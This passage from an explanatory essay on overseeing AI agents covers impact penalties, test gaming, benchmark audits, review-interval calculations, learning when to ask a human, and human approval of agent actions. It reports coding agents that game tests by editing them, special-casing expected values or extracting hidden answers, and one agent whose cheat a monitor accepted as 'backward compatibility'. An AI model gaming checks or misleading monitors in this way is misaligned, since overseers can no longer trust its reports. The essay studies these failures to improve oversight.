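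*Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives two reasons to doubt the value of using a language model trained to predict human writing as a ready-made *D*. The formal guarantee no longer applies, and the method gains little for the computation it requires. Selecting the top tenth provides only log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits of selection, yet the system has to generate about ten candidates for each one it uses. Developers would probably get more capable systems by training a larger model for longer.

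### Penalties for side effects

Quantilizers limit how unusual an agent's choices can be. An impact penalty instead reduces the agent's reward according to how much it changes its surroundings, so further work incurs a penalty even when nobody has listed what it might damage.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested a penalty called attainable utility preservation. It compares each action with doing nothing, and measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The agent trains on the adjusted reward

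*R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*N*) × Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

*R* is the ordinary reward for action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The designer supplies *N* auxiliary goals, which need not resemble anything people want. *Q*ᵢ is the reward the agent could still collect for goal *i* after the action, and λ scales the penalty.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals and λ is 0.5. Deleting the only copy of a folder lowers what the agent could achieve on the first goal from 10 to 4 and leaves the second unchanged. The average change is 3 and the penalty is 1.5, which outweighs a reward of 1 for the space saved. Moving the folder to the recycle bin changes very little, because the agent can move it back. The formula ignores the direction of the change, so it penalizes gaining abilities as much as losing them. Getting an administrator's password that raised the figure for the first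 goal from 10 to 16 would also result in a penalty of 1.5. This should discourage an agent from collecting access that its task doesn't require.

Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of coloured cells grow and die. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells but not for protecting fragile green patterns, and the researchers counted damage to these patterns as side effects. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a program derived from random exploration. The table compares the agent with one trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

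| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

With a simpler penalty, on any difference from the starting position, the agent caused fewer side effects in the second and third tasks but also earned less reward. In the fourth task, where the surroundings change without the agent, it usually wandered and earned no reward. Measuring the change in what remains possible therefore seems better than measuring all change, at least when the surroundings change on their own.

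The main practical difficulty is choosing λ. When Turner and colleagues raised its final value from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious. At still higher values it stopped moving entirely, so it avoided side effects but never started the job. The method also needs a "do nothing" action, and it can miss effects too distant to change what the agent could later achieve. On a shared drive, for example, losing a colleague's photographs might hardly affect any goal the agent could pursue there.

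### Passing the test without doing the task

Programmers usually use tests, rather than probabilities and penalties, to determine when an agent has finished. A test runs a piece of code and compares the result with an expected value, and the agent is done when all the tests pass. This end point is clear, but the agent may pass the tests without doing what people wanted.

Researchers call it specification gaming when a system does well on the stated objective but badly by its designer's real standard. Specification gaming during training is the reward hacking that MONA targets. Carey lists several cases. An agent learned to steer a boat in small circles, hitting the same bonus repeatedly without finishing the race. Simulated creatures meant to move fast grew long legs and fell over. Simulated swimmers gained free energy by exploiting errors in their simulator's physics. The objectives in these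 cases rewarded behavior the designers didn't want, whereas the reward in CoinRun was correct.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often coding agents do this by giving them tasks they could not pass honestly. The researchers had a language model alter the tests for existing programming problems so that they contradicted the written task. In the "one-off" version, one test checks for a wrong value, for example 3 where the correct answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results from the same code. The agents were told to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had gone against its instructions.

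On 349 realistic multi-file problems, GPT-5 passed the one-off tests 76% of the time and the conflicting tests 54% of the time. On 103 short algorithmic problems, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off tests. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected value. GPT-5 once replaced an error code with an object that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests both passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once added a counter that made a function give a different answer the second time it ran.

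Several changes to the set-up reduced cheating:

- **Wording.** On the short conflicting problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest. On the realistic ones, the stricter wording lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%.
- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then solved fewer ordinary problems. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and prevented edits, though agents could still write code to fit the tests they saw.
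- **Number of attempts.** Allowing several submissions raised honest success from 80% to 83% on average, and cheating from 33% to 38%. A larger budget thus has a price even when the extra attempts are free.
- **A way out.** When agents could submit a flag that asked for human intervention and ended the run, GPT-5's rate on the realistic conflicting problems fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

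The last result suggests that the completion criterion was part of the problem. The main set-up kept agents working for a fixed number of turns and reported each failed submission back to them, so they had no effective way to obey the instruction to stop. The flag let an agent finish by reporting that the task could not be done, and a human could then decide what to do about the faulty test.

The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still behave this way. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon doesn't show how long the model can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats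 so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task disallows. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed details of the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

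| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Excluding the attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

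METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was overt enough to detect. METR would worry more if later models showed much less cheating, because they might have learned to hide it. A falling rate of detected cheating is therefore hard to interpret unless testers can independently find out what the model did.

### When people write the wrong test

The tests in ImpossibleBench were wrong on purpose. Many ordinary tests are wrong by accident, even after careful review.

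SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, which developers long used to measure coding agents. Each problem comes from a real bug that someone has since fixed, and the agent's solution must pass tests the agent can't see. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed every candidate problem to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what a later audit found among the problems they kept.

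OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that o3 did not solve consistently, so they were not a random sample. At least six experienced engineers then examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

The 59.4% flaw rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the audit sampled problems that models had failed. Tests that reject correct solutions cause failures, so problems with such tests were more likely to enter the sample. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. The audit would also mostly miss tests that are too lenient, since those let models pass.

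The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details of one particular solution. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. One task described a single error in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three errors, so models that did exactly what the task asked often failed.

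Some models passed anyway because they had seen the solutions in training, and hiding a test from an agent does not help much if the agent already knows the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the task description did not include, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

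OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter marked 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Human engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates the true share at about 30% and has withdrawn its recommendation.

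This audit did find lenient tests, which let incomplete work pass. The engineers named them as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. By then, the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Scores can therefore be too high as well as too low, so adding back the unfair failures is not enough to correct them.

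### What each criterion can miss

Visible tests, hidden tests and human acceptance fail in different ways, both by accepting bad work and by rejecting good work.

| Criterion | Bad work it can accept | Good work it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent can read | Code written to fit the tests, or work that breaks an untested requirement | A correct solution that takes a different form from the one expected |
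| Hidden tests | Incomplete work the tests don't cover, or answers the model remembers or extracts | A correct solution that lacks some detail the task never stated |
| Human acceptance | Faults the reviewer overlooks or a convincing excuse conceals | An unfamiliar solution the reviewer doesn't recognise as correct |

A clear advantage of human acceptance is that a reviewer can object to something nobody thought to write down, such as an agent meeting the $400 target by moving files to another department's account. But the history of SWE-bench Verified shows that careful reviewers can miss a lot, even when they have time and are looking for faults.

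Explanations can also mislead a reviewer. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to spot cheating in the transcripts. The models caught 86–89% of cases on the short problems but only 42–65% on the realistic ones. In one case, an agent wrote code that prioritized an outdated setting, the opposite of its task, and justified this as "backward compatibility". The monitor accepted the excuse. People might have done better, but a busy colleague who reads only the agent's summary would have less information than the monitor had.

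For the shared drive, the team could use all three. The provider's invoice is a good visible test because the agent can't edit it. As a hidden test, the team could secretly list some files that must survive. If the agent wrongly deletes 5% of needed files, a random list of 20 needed files has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of including at least one deleted file, and a list of 60 has a 95% chance. A team member could then check the recycle bin before anyone empties it, while mistakes can still be undone.

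The agent would also need a way to end the job without meeting the target. It might find that it can't get the bill below $400 without deleting client files. The team probably chose $400 before anyone knew what was on the drive, and would rather hear that the lowest safe figure is $430 than have the agent delete those files to reach the target.

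## How often must a system ask a human?

A completion test reveals mistakes only at the end of a job. By then, an agent that misfiled a folder at step 40 of the storage job may have taken 560 more steps that relied on the wrong location. Checking earlier leaves less to repair, but every check takes a person away from other work. If people can undo the agent's mistakes, a short calculation gives the best interval between checks.

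### Reversible mistakes

Suppose each review costs *c*, the agent makes an error at any given step with a small probability ε, and each error does damage *d* per step until someone catches it. A person reviews the work every *k* steps, so reviewing costs *c*/*k* per step. An error is equally likely to happen anywhere between two reviews. On average it therefore lasts *k*/2 steps and does damage *dk*/2. The total cost per step is

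*c*/*k* + ε*dk*/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The cost is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*k*² + ε*d*/2, equals zero, which gives

*k* = √(2*c*/(ε*d*)).

If a review takes five minutes, the agent makes an error once in 100 steps, and each step before anyone notices adds 0.1 minutes of repair work, then *c* = 5, ε = 0.01 and *d* = 0.1. The best interval is √(10/0.001) = 100 steps. Over the 600-step storage job, the costs in minutes are:

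| Steps between reviews | Reviewing | Repairing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.3 | about 3,000 |
| 50 | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| 100 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 200 | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| 600 | 5 | 180 | 185 |

Reviewing twice or half as often as is optimal raises the total cost by only 25%, so rough estimates of *c*, ε and *d* are good enough. Continuous control costs fifty times as much as reviewing at the best interval, and a single review at the end costs about three times as much. The best review frequency is proportional to the square root of the error rate, so an agent that makes a hundredth as many errors still needs a tenth as many reviews.

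The term *c* should include only the fixed part of a review, such as stopping one's own work and recalling what the agent is doing. Reading the log of 600 steps takes about the same total time however a person divides it up, so reading time doesn't affect the best interval between reviews.

Engineers who run supercomputers solve the same problem when they decide how often a long calculation should save its state. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple derivation of a rule from 1974. If a save takes time *T*ₛ and failures are on average *T*f apart, the calculation loses the least time by saving every √(2*T*f*T*ₛ). This is the review formula with *c* = *T*ₛ, ε = 1/*T*f and *d* = 1, since each lost step takes one step to redo. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) states that the average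 time from the last save to a failure is half the interval, whatever the distribution of failures. The *k*/2 in the review formula should therefore be fairly accurate even if an agent's errors don't arrive at a steady rate.

The comparison also points to a risk when errors stay hidden. Saxena and colleagues find that if errors take very long to detect, the time between saves should be at least as long as the detection delay. Otherwise the calculation may save a state that the error has already corrupted. Similarly, a backup of the shared drive made after a wrong deletion doesn't contain the deleted file, so a team that reviews monthly but keeps only last night's backup can't undo most of the wrong deletions it finds.

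Reviewers also miss things. Suppose each review catches an existing error with probability *q*. The error waits *k*/2 steps for its first review and needs 1/*q* reviews on average, so it lasts

*k*/2 + *k*(1/*q* − 1) = *k*(1/*q* − 1/2) steps.

Replacing *k*/2 with this changes the best interval to √(*c*/(ε*d*(1/*q* − 1/2))). At *q* = 0.5, the interval falls from 100 steps to about 58, and the total cost rises by 73%.

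The formula assumes that each review is an independent chance to catch the error. But a reviewer who misses a misfiled folder because they don't know what the folder is for will probably miss it next time too, and reviewing more often won't help. More frequent reviews may also lower *q* by causing approval fatigue, in which case the formula gives an interval that is too short. A team can't derive *q* from theory but can estimate it by planting a few known errors.

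Damage may grow faster than the formula assumes if later steps build on earlier ones. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models tasks, such as editing an image, in which users confirm some steps and errors compound. If each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, the best schedule has a check at nearly every step. The number of checks drops quickly once the success rate exceeds 80%, and at 99% one check at the end is enough. With the parameter values used here, the simpler formula puts the first review of a 99% reliable agent at step 100, so a shorter task would also get only a final check.

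### When nobody can undo the mistake

If an error does all its damage *D* at once and nobody can repair it, the cost per step becomes *c*/*k* + ε*D*. The second term no longer depends on *k*, so the cost keeps falling as the interval grows, and never reviewing minimizes it. This happens because a review that comes after an irreversible action can't change its effects.

A person therefore has to approve such an action before it happens. An approval that stops a share *q* of errors is worth its cost if

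*q*ε*D* > *c*.

If there is a 1% chance that the recycle bin contains a file that would take 40 hours to recreate, emptying the bin loses 24 minutes of work on average. Even a reviewer who catches half of such errors saves 12 minutes on average, more than the five minutes the review takes.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends this comparison to a whole stream of actions. Let *h* be the expected harm from one unreviewed action. If errors don't spread, people should review every action when *h* is greater than *c*, and otherwise none. If unreviewed errors lead to further errors, each additional unreviewed action does more harm. When *h* is below *c*, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is then

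*a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*bh*),

up to a maximum of 1, where *b* measures how strongly errors spread. With *h* = 0.3*c* and *b* = 1.5, this share is 0.78. People should therefore review about a fifth of the actions, although no single action would justify a review by itself.

Many office actions are reversible for a limited time. If the recycle bin keeps files for thirty days, a mistaken deletion can be undone until day 30 but not afterwards. The review formula still applies to deletions, but the interval between reviews must be shorter than thirty days, even if the formula gives a longer one.

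The agent must also wait for the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an agent keeps working while a question is pending, a human may refuse an action that other completed actions already depend on. But stopping everything lets one ambiguous case block unrelated, low-risk work. A storage agent could hold back only the deletion it asked about and anything that depends on it, and keep compressing videos elsewhere.

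These calculations need an error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave one to an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up any of nine items in a draft. In the prompt, each lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours. Checking all nine items took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile when the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. The model checked either nothing or everything in 96% of reviews, and it switched from nothing to everything between stated rates of 2% and 5%. That is close to the right threshold, although partial checks would also have had some value. An agent working on an unfamiliar drive isn't given an error rate, and it can't find out by trial and error which deletions are disastrous.

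### Learning when to ask

Russell's machine, described earlier, asks a human when the answer is worth more than the trouble of getting it. To judge this, it needs a reasonable probability distribution over what people want. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether an agent without such a distribution can learn when to ask.

In each of *T* rounds, the agent sees an input *x*, which describes its situation, and either acts or asks a mentor. The mentor has a fixed policy and shows the agent what it would do. An action's payoff, between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as losing the only copy of a client's records. The agent never observes these payoffs, since in reality one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not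 how likely it was.

The agent's objective is the product of the payoffs, which equals its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. Most learning theory uses the sum instead. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent with a payoff of 0.999 every time and an agent with 999 payoffs of 1 and one of 0 both have a sum of 999, but their products are about 0.37 and 0. Learning theorists usually accept any number of mistakes if the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but here the total chance of catastrophe has to shrink.

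Plaut and colleagues measure regret, which is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They also need some link between situations, or an answer about one folder would never help with another. Their assumption, local generalisation, is that the mentor's action in a similar situation *x*′ is nearly as safe in *x* as the mentor's action for *x* itself:

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × distance between *x* and *x*′.

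Here μ is the payoff, π is the mentor's policy and *L* is a constant. If *L* is 1 and two situations are 0.02 apart, using the mentor's answer from one situation in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most two percentage points.

Their first theorem is that if an algorithm's rate of asking falls towards zero as *T* grows, its expected regret approaches 1 in the worst case. Catastrophe is then nearly certain, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

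The proof places all inputs on a line divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in the next. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with *L* = 1. The agent can learn about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it chooses the riskier action in about 450,000 rounds. Each of those choices carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they reduce the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to about e^−11.25, or 1 in 77,000.

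The second theorem is positive and says that some algorithm's regret and rate of asking both approach zero if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. Learnable here means that the class can't produce every combination of answers. "Delete files older than some cut-off date" is a simple class, because no cut-off deletes the newer of two files and keeps the older. Theorists measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for cut-off dates and grows without limit in the proof of the negative theorem. A finite VC dimension is sufficient if the inputs aren't too concentrated in any one region. If an adversary can choose every input, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

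The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It asks the mentor with a small probability and lowers the weight of policies that would have answered differently, which limits the number of mistakes. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every recorded situation in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. This limits how bad a single mistake can be.

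How often an agent must ask about files on a shared drive depends largely on why people keep them. If a few principles explain nearly all of the team's choices, the agent can learn them and soon stop asking. But if every client folder has its own unrelated exception, the drive is like the line with 10,000 sections, and an agent that rarely asks is dangerous no matter how well it reasons.

### Actions that change what comes next

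In the 2024 model, an agent only has to avoid catastrophe, so it can succeed without getting any work done. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds ordinary rewards and lets each action affect which states the agent can reach later. Nobody resets the agent after a mistake.

A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without help can't tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Some earlier definitions of regret would count an agent in Hell as successful, because all its remaining actions are equally good. The 2025 definition compares the total rewards the agent and the mentor get when they start in the same state and each follows its own path.

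Under assumptions like those of the earlier theorem, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking goes to zero. The central step of the proof shows that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general must also keep the agent's states close to those the mentor would have reached, so the agent earns similar rewards.

However, the rate of asking can fall extremely slowly. In the bound, the number of questions grows as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the share of steps at which the agent asks is:

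| Dimensions | After a million steps | After a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

The table shows how the guarantee scales, and a real agent might need to ask far fewer questions. But describing the state of an office drive surely takes more than ten numbers, and at 100 dimensions the guarantee would still hold if a human were in control almost continuously for a billion steps. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large *n* and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

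### Real agents and fallible mentors

Language-model agents start with an enormous amount of such data, so they don't have to ask about every part of an unfamiliar environment, but the other assumptions are harder to meet.

The algorithm must measure perfectly how far a situation is from earlier ones. This amounts to perfectly detecting unfamiliar situations, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem. For example, two backup folders may have similar names, sizes and dates, but only one may hold the last copy of some credentials. A suitable description of the drive would place them far apart, but an agent that relies on names and dates would have no reason to ask.

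The theory also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant. If a client has started to dispute an invoice and nobody has recorded this on the drive, a storage agent can't see it. The agent might then be confident that a folder is safe to delete, and would have no reason to ask.

In the theorems, the mentor also has to answer every question with the action they would take, whereas GPT-6 Astra's requests for permission in AISI's simulation got only an automated reply. Most approval systems provide less than the theorems require, because someone approving a request only has to accept the agent's action, while a mentor has to think of one.

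Human mentors make mistakes, and regret doesn't count mistakes that the agent shares with its mentor. Suppose a mentor's policy has a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the mentor has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and an agent with no regret does equally badly. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

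An inconsistent mentor violates the assumptions more directly. The theorems allow a mentor to be wrong but require the mentor to follow one fixed policy. A person who protects a folder on Monday and approves its deletion on Friday, after eighty other requests, isn't following one. Kosoy's earlier work, which Plaut and colleagues discuss, shows that an agent can do better than a mentor who sometimes makes poor choices. But that mentor must never take an unsafe action, and the result covers only finitely many states and hypotheses.

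### Human correction during training

These theorems use a mentor both to protect the agent and to teach it. Researchers had used human correction for teaching well before then, to deal with a learner's compounding errors.

The simplest way to train a system by imitation is to record an expert and teach the system to predict the expert's actions. The recordings show only situations that the expert got into. After its first mistake, the system may face a situation it has never seen, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a system errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, it can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes over *T* steps of acting on its own. For 600 steps and ε = 0.001, that is up to 360 mistakes.

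Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains the system on the situations it gets itself into:

1. The expert performs the task, and the system learns to imitate the recording.
2. The system performs the task, and the expert labels each situation with the correct action.
3. The developers add these labels to all the earlier data and train the system again.
4. They repeat the second and third steps, and keep the version that does best in validation.

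With enough rounds, the expected number of mistakes grows roughly as *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. With *u* = 1 and the same numbers, the bound falls from 360 mistakes to about 0.6. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears. DAgger therefore works best when an expert could recover from the learner's mistakes.

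Ross and colleagues trained a system to steer a kart in a racing game from images, with a human as the expert. Plain imitation did not improve with more data, since nearly all the laps were alike and none showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle because the expert always jumped well before reaching one. DAgger's training rounds included those situations, and the system learned to get unstuck.

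DAgger demands a lot of work from the expert, who must label every situation in the second step. Later methods reduced this work. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), HG-DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases the decision on how novel or risky a situation is. *UniIntervene++* trains a second system to decide when to intervene in a robot's work, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over if necessary.

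For language models, the expert is often another model. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a larger model correct two small coding agents. The larger model took fewer turns as training went on. The agents solved 27.3% and 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative training method. The benchmark's faulty tests matter less here, because all the methods faced the same ones. The result supports DAgger's account of compounding errors. However, the small agents can pick up any mistaken habits the larger model has without a person seeing them.

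### The labour of blocking every bad action

DAgger lets the learner make mistakes during training and then corrects them. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent the worst mistakes. A person watched an agent learn an Atari game, blocked each catastrophic action and substituted a safe one. Each time, the agent also received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a classifier called the Blocker, trained on the person's decisions, took over for the rest of the training.

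The researchers counted certain events as catastrophes, all of which a person could prevent at the last moment. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own barriers. The agents with oversight caused no catastrophes and learned to play well, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game.

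Agents that received large penalties but no blocking never quite stopped taking catastrophic actions. In Pong, this seems to have happened because the agent forgot what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten as it kept learning. Good behaviour at one moment therefore did not justify removing the Blocker later.

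Blocking was less successful in Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, which the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The final rate was 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

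The human time needed to train a Blocker is

*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*,

where *t* is the time a person needs for one observation, *N* is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations for each such example. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations per example, or about four and a half hours in total. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. Had the researchers started with an agent that was already this careful, a person would have needed 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game in which falling off a ledge would be the catastrophe, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

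Each example of a mistake thus takes longer to collect when the agent is more careful. If a storage agent proposes one disastrous deletion in 100,000, its log will contain too few of them to train a reliable filter. Saunders and colleagues proposed seeking out catastrophes deliberately, perhaps first in simulation, and calling a person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar state. They added that an algorithm deciding when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Plaut later proved that, under certain conditions, an agent can become nearly that reliable.

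These figures come from agents that learned from scratch over millions of frames. A modern language model has already learned that deleting the only copy of something is bad, so it may need few examples. That reduces *N*, but people still need to find out how the model behaves in the rare cases where what it learned fails.

### Instructions that go out of date

Even an agent that made no errors would have to ask a human again if it ran for long enough. Suppose a team tells its agent in January to archive every project once it has been closed for more than a year. In June, the team starts preparing for an audit and needs those projects daily. The agent still follows the instruction exactly, but the instruction no longer serves the team's purpose.

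People set narrow aims like this one as means to other ends, and the means change with circumstances. An agent that learns only such aims therefore needs a continuing source of information about them. Similarly, a ship's autopilot keeps measuring its heading because no rudder plan made in port could allow for every wind and current. The comparison is imperfect because a ship's destination usually stays the same during the voyage, whereas people may change their goals or only discover them along the way.

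The review formula gives a rough interval for asking again if we replace the error rate with the rate at which the purpose changes, and *d* with the daily cost of following an outdated instruction. If the purpose changes once in 100 days on average, an outdated instruction costs $20 a day, and a question costs $10 of someone's time, the best interval is √(2 × 10/(0.01 × 20)) = 10 days. This interval doesn't depend on the agent's reliability, so better training alone would not lengthen it.

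People will often tell the agent when they change their minds, without being asked, but the colleague who planned the audit may not know that the agent exists, and the person who started the agent may have left. A capable agent could also notice the change itself, for instance from a sudden increase in people opening archived projects. This feedback might make many explicit questions unnecessary, but only if the agent treats it as information about its purpose. An agent that treats its January instruction as final might see people restoring the projects as an obstacle, much as Russell expects machines with fixed objectives to resist interference.

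The wording of the question also matters, because "Do you still want old projects archived?" is likely to get a routine yes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a request for a human decision name the outcome at stake, list the options, give a recommendation, explain why the system can't decide, and be answerable in one line. For example, the agent might report that people restored 14 archived projects this week and ask whether to pause archiving until the audit is over.

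More specific instructions also tend to go out of date sooner. The narrow rule about closed projects leaves the agent few decisions, but it lasted only until June. "Keep storage costs reasonable without getting in anyone's way" would still have applied after the audit, but it leaves the agent almost every decision. A team that prefers narrow rules could give each one an expiry date, so that archiving stops unless someone renews the rule. If everyone forgets about the agent, the team pays for some extra storage, which is easier to fix than months of archiving files that people need.

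## Can a person control a system by approving every action?

An outdated rule does less harm under continuous control, because a person sees every action before it runs and can refuse one that no longer makes sense. This takes far more time than periodic review. It could still be worthwhile for important work if people refused most of the harmful actions they saw, but experiments from 2026 suggest that people often approve such actions.

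### What 1,053 testers approved

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced this default with an automated reviewer on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for this decision, including an experiment that compared the reviewer with people.

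Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

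Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers also refused less often as sessions went on, from about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the reviewer disagreed, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

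| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed, so adding a person to the reviewer would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people and the reviewer made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have refused about 16 of those commands.

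At these rates, requiring a person to approve each of the storage job's 600 actions would offer little protection. If the agent proposed one disastrous deletion at a random point, the person would have about a 6% chance of refusing it, since (50 × 17% + 550 × 5%)/600 ≈ 6%.

With this many testers, random error is only about two percentage points either way, but the artificial setting could matter much more. The testers were not protecting their own files, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose the moment for the dangerous command, so part of the decline could reflect differences between testers, since those who click through requests quickly reach the fiftieth sooner. Anthropic also has an interest in results that favour the automated reviewer, because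 it sells Claude Code, which is more useful if it can run for hours unattended.

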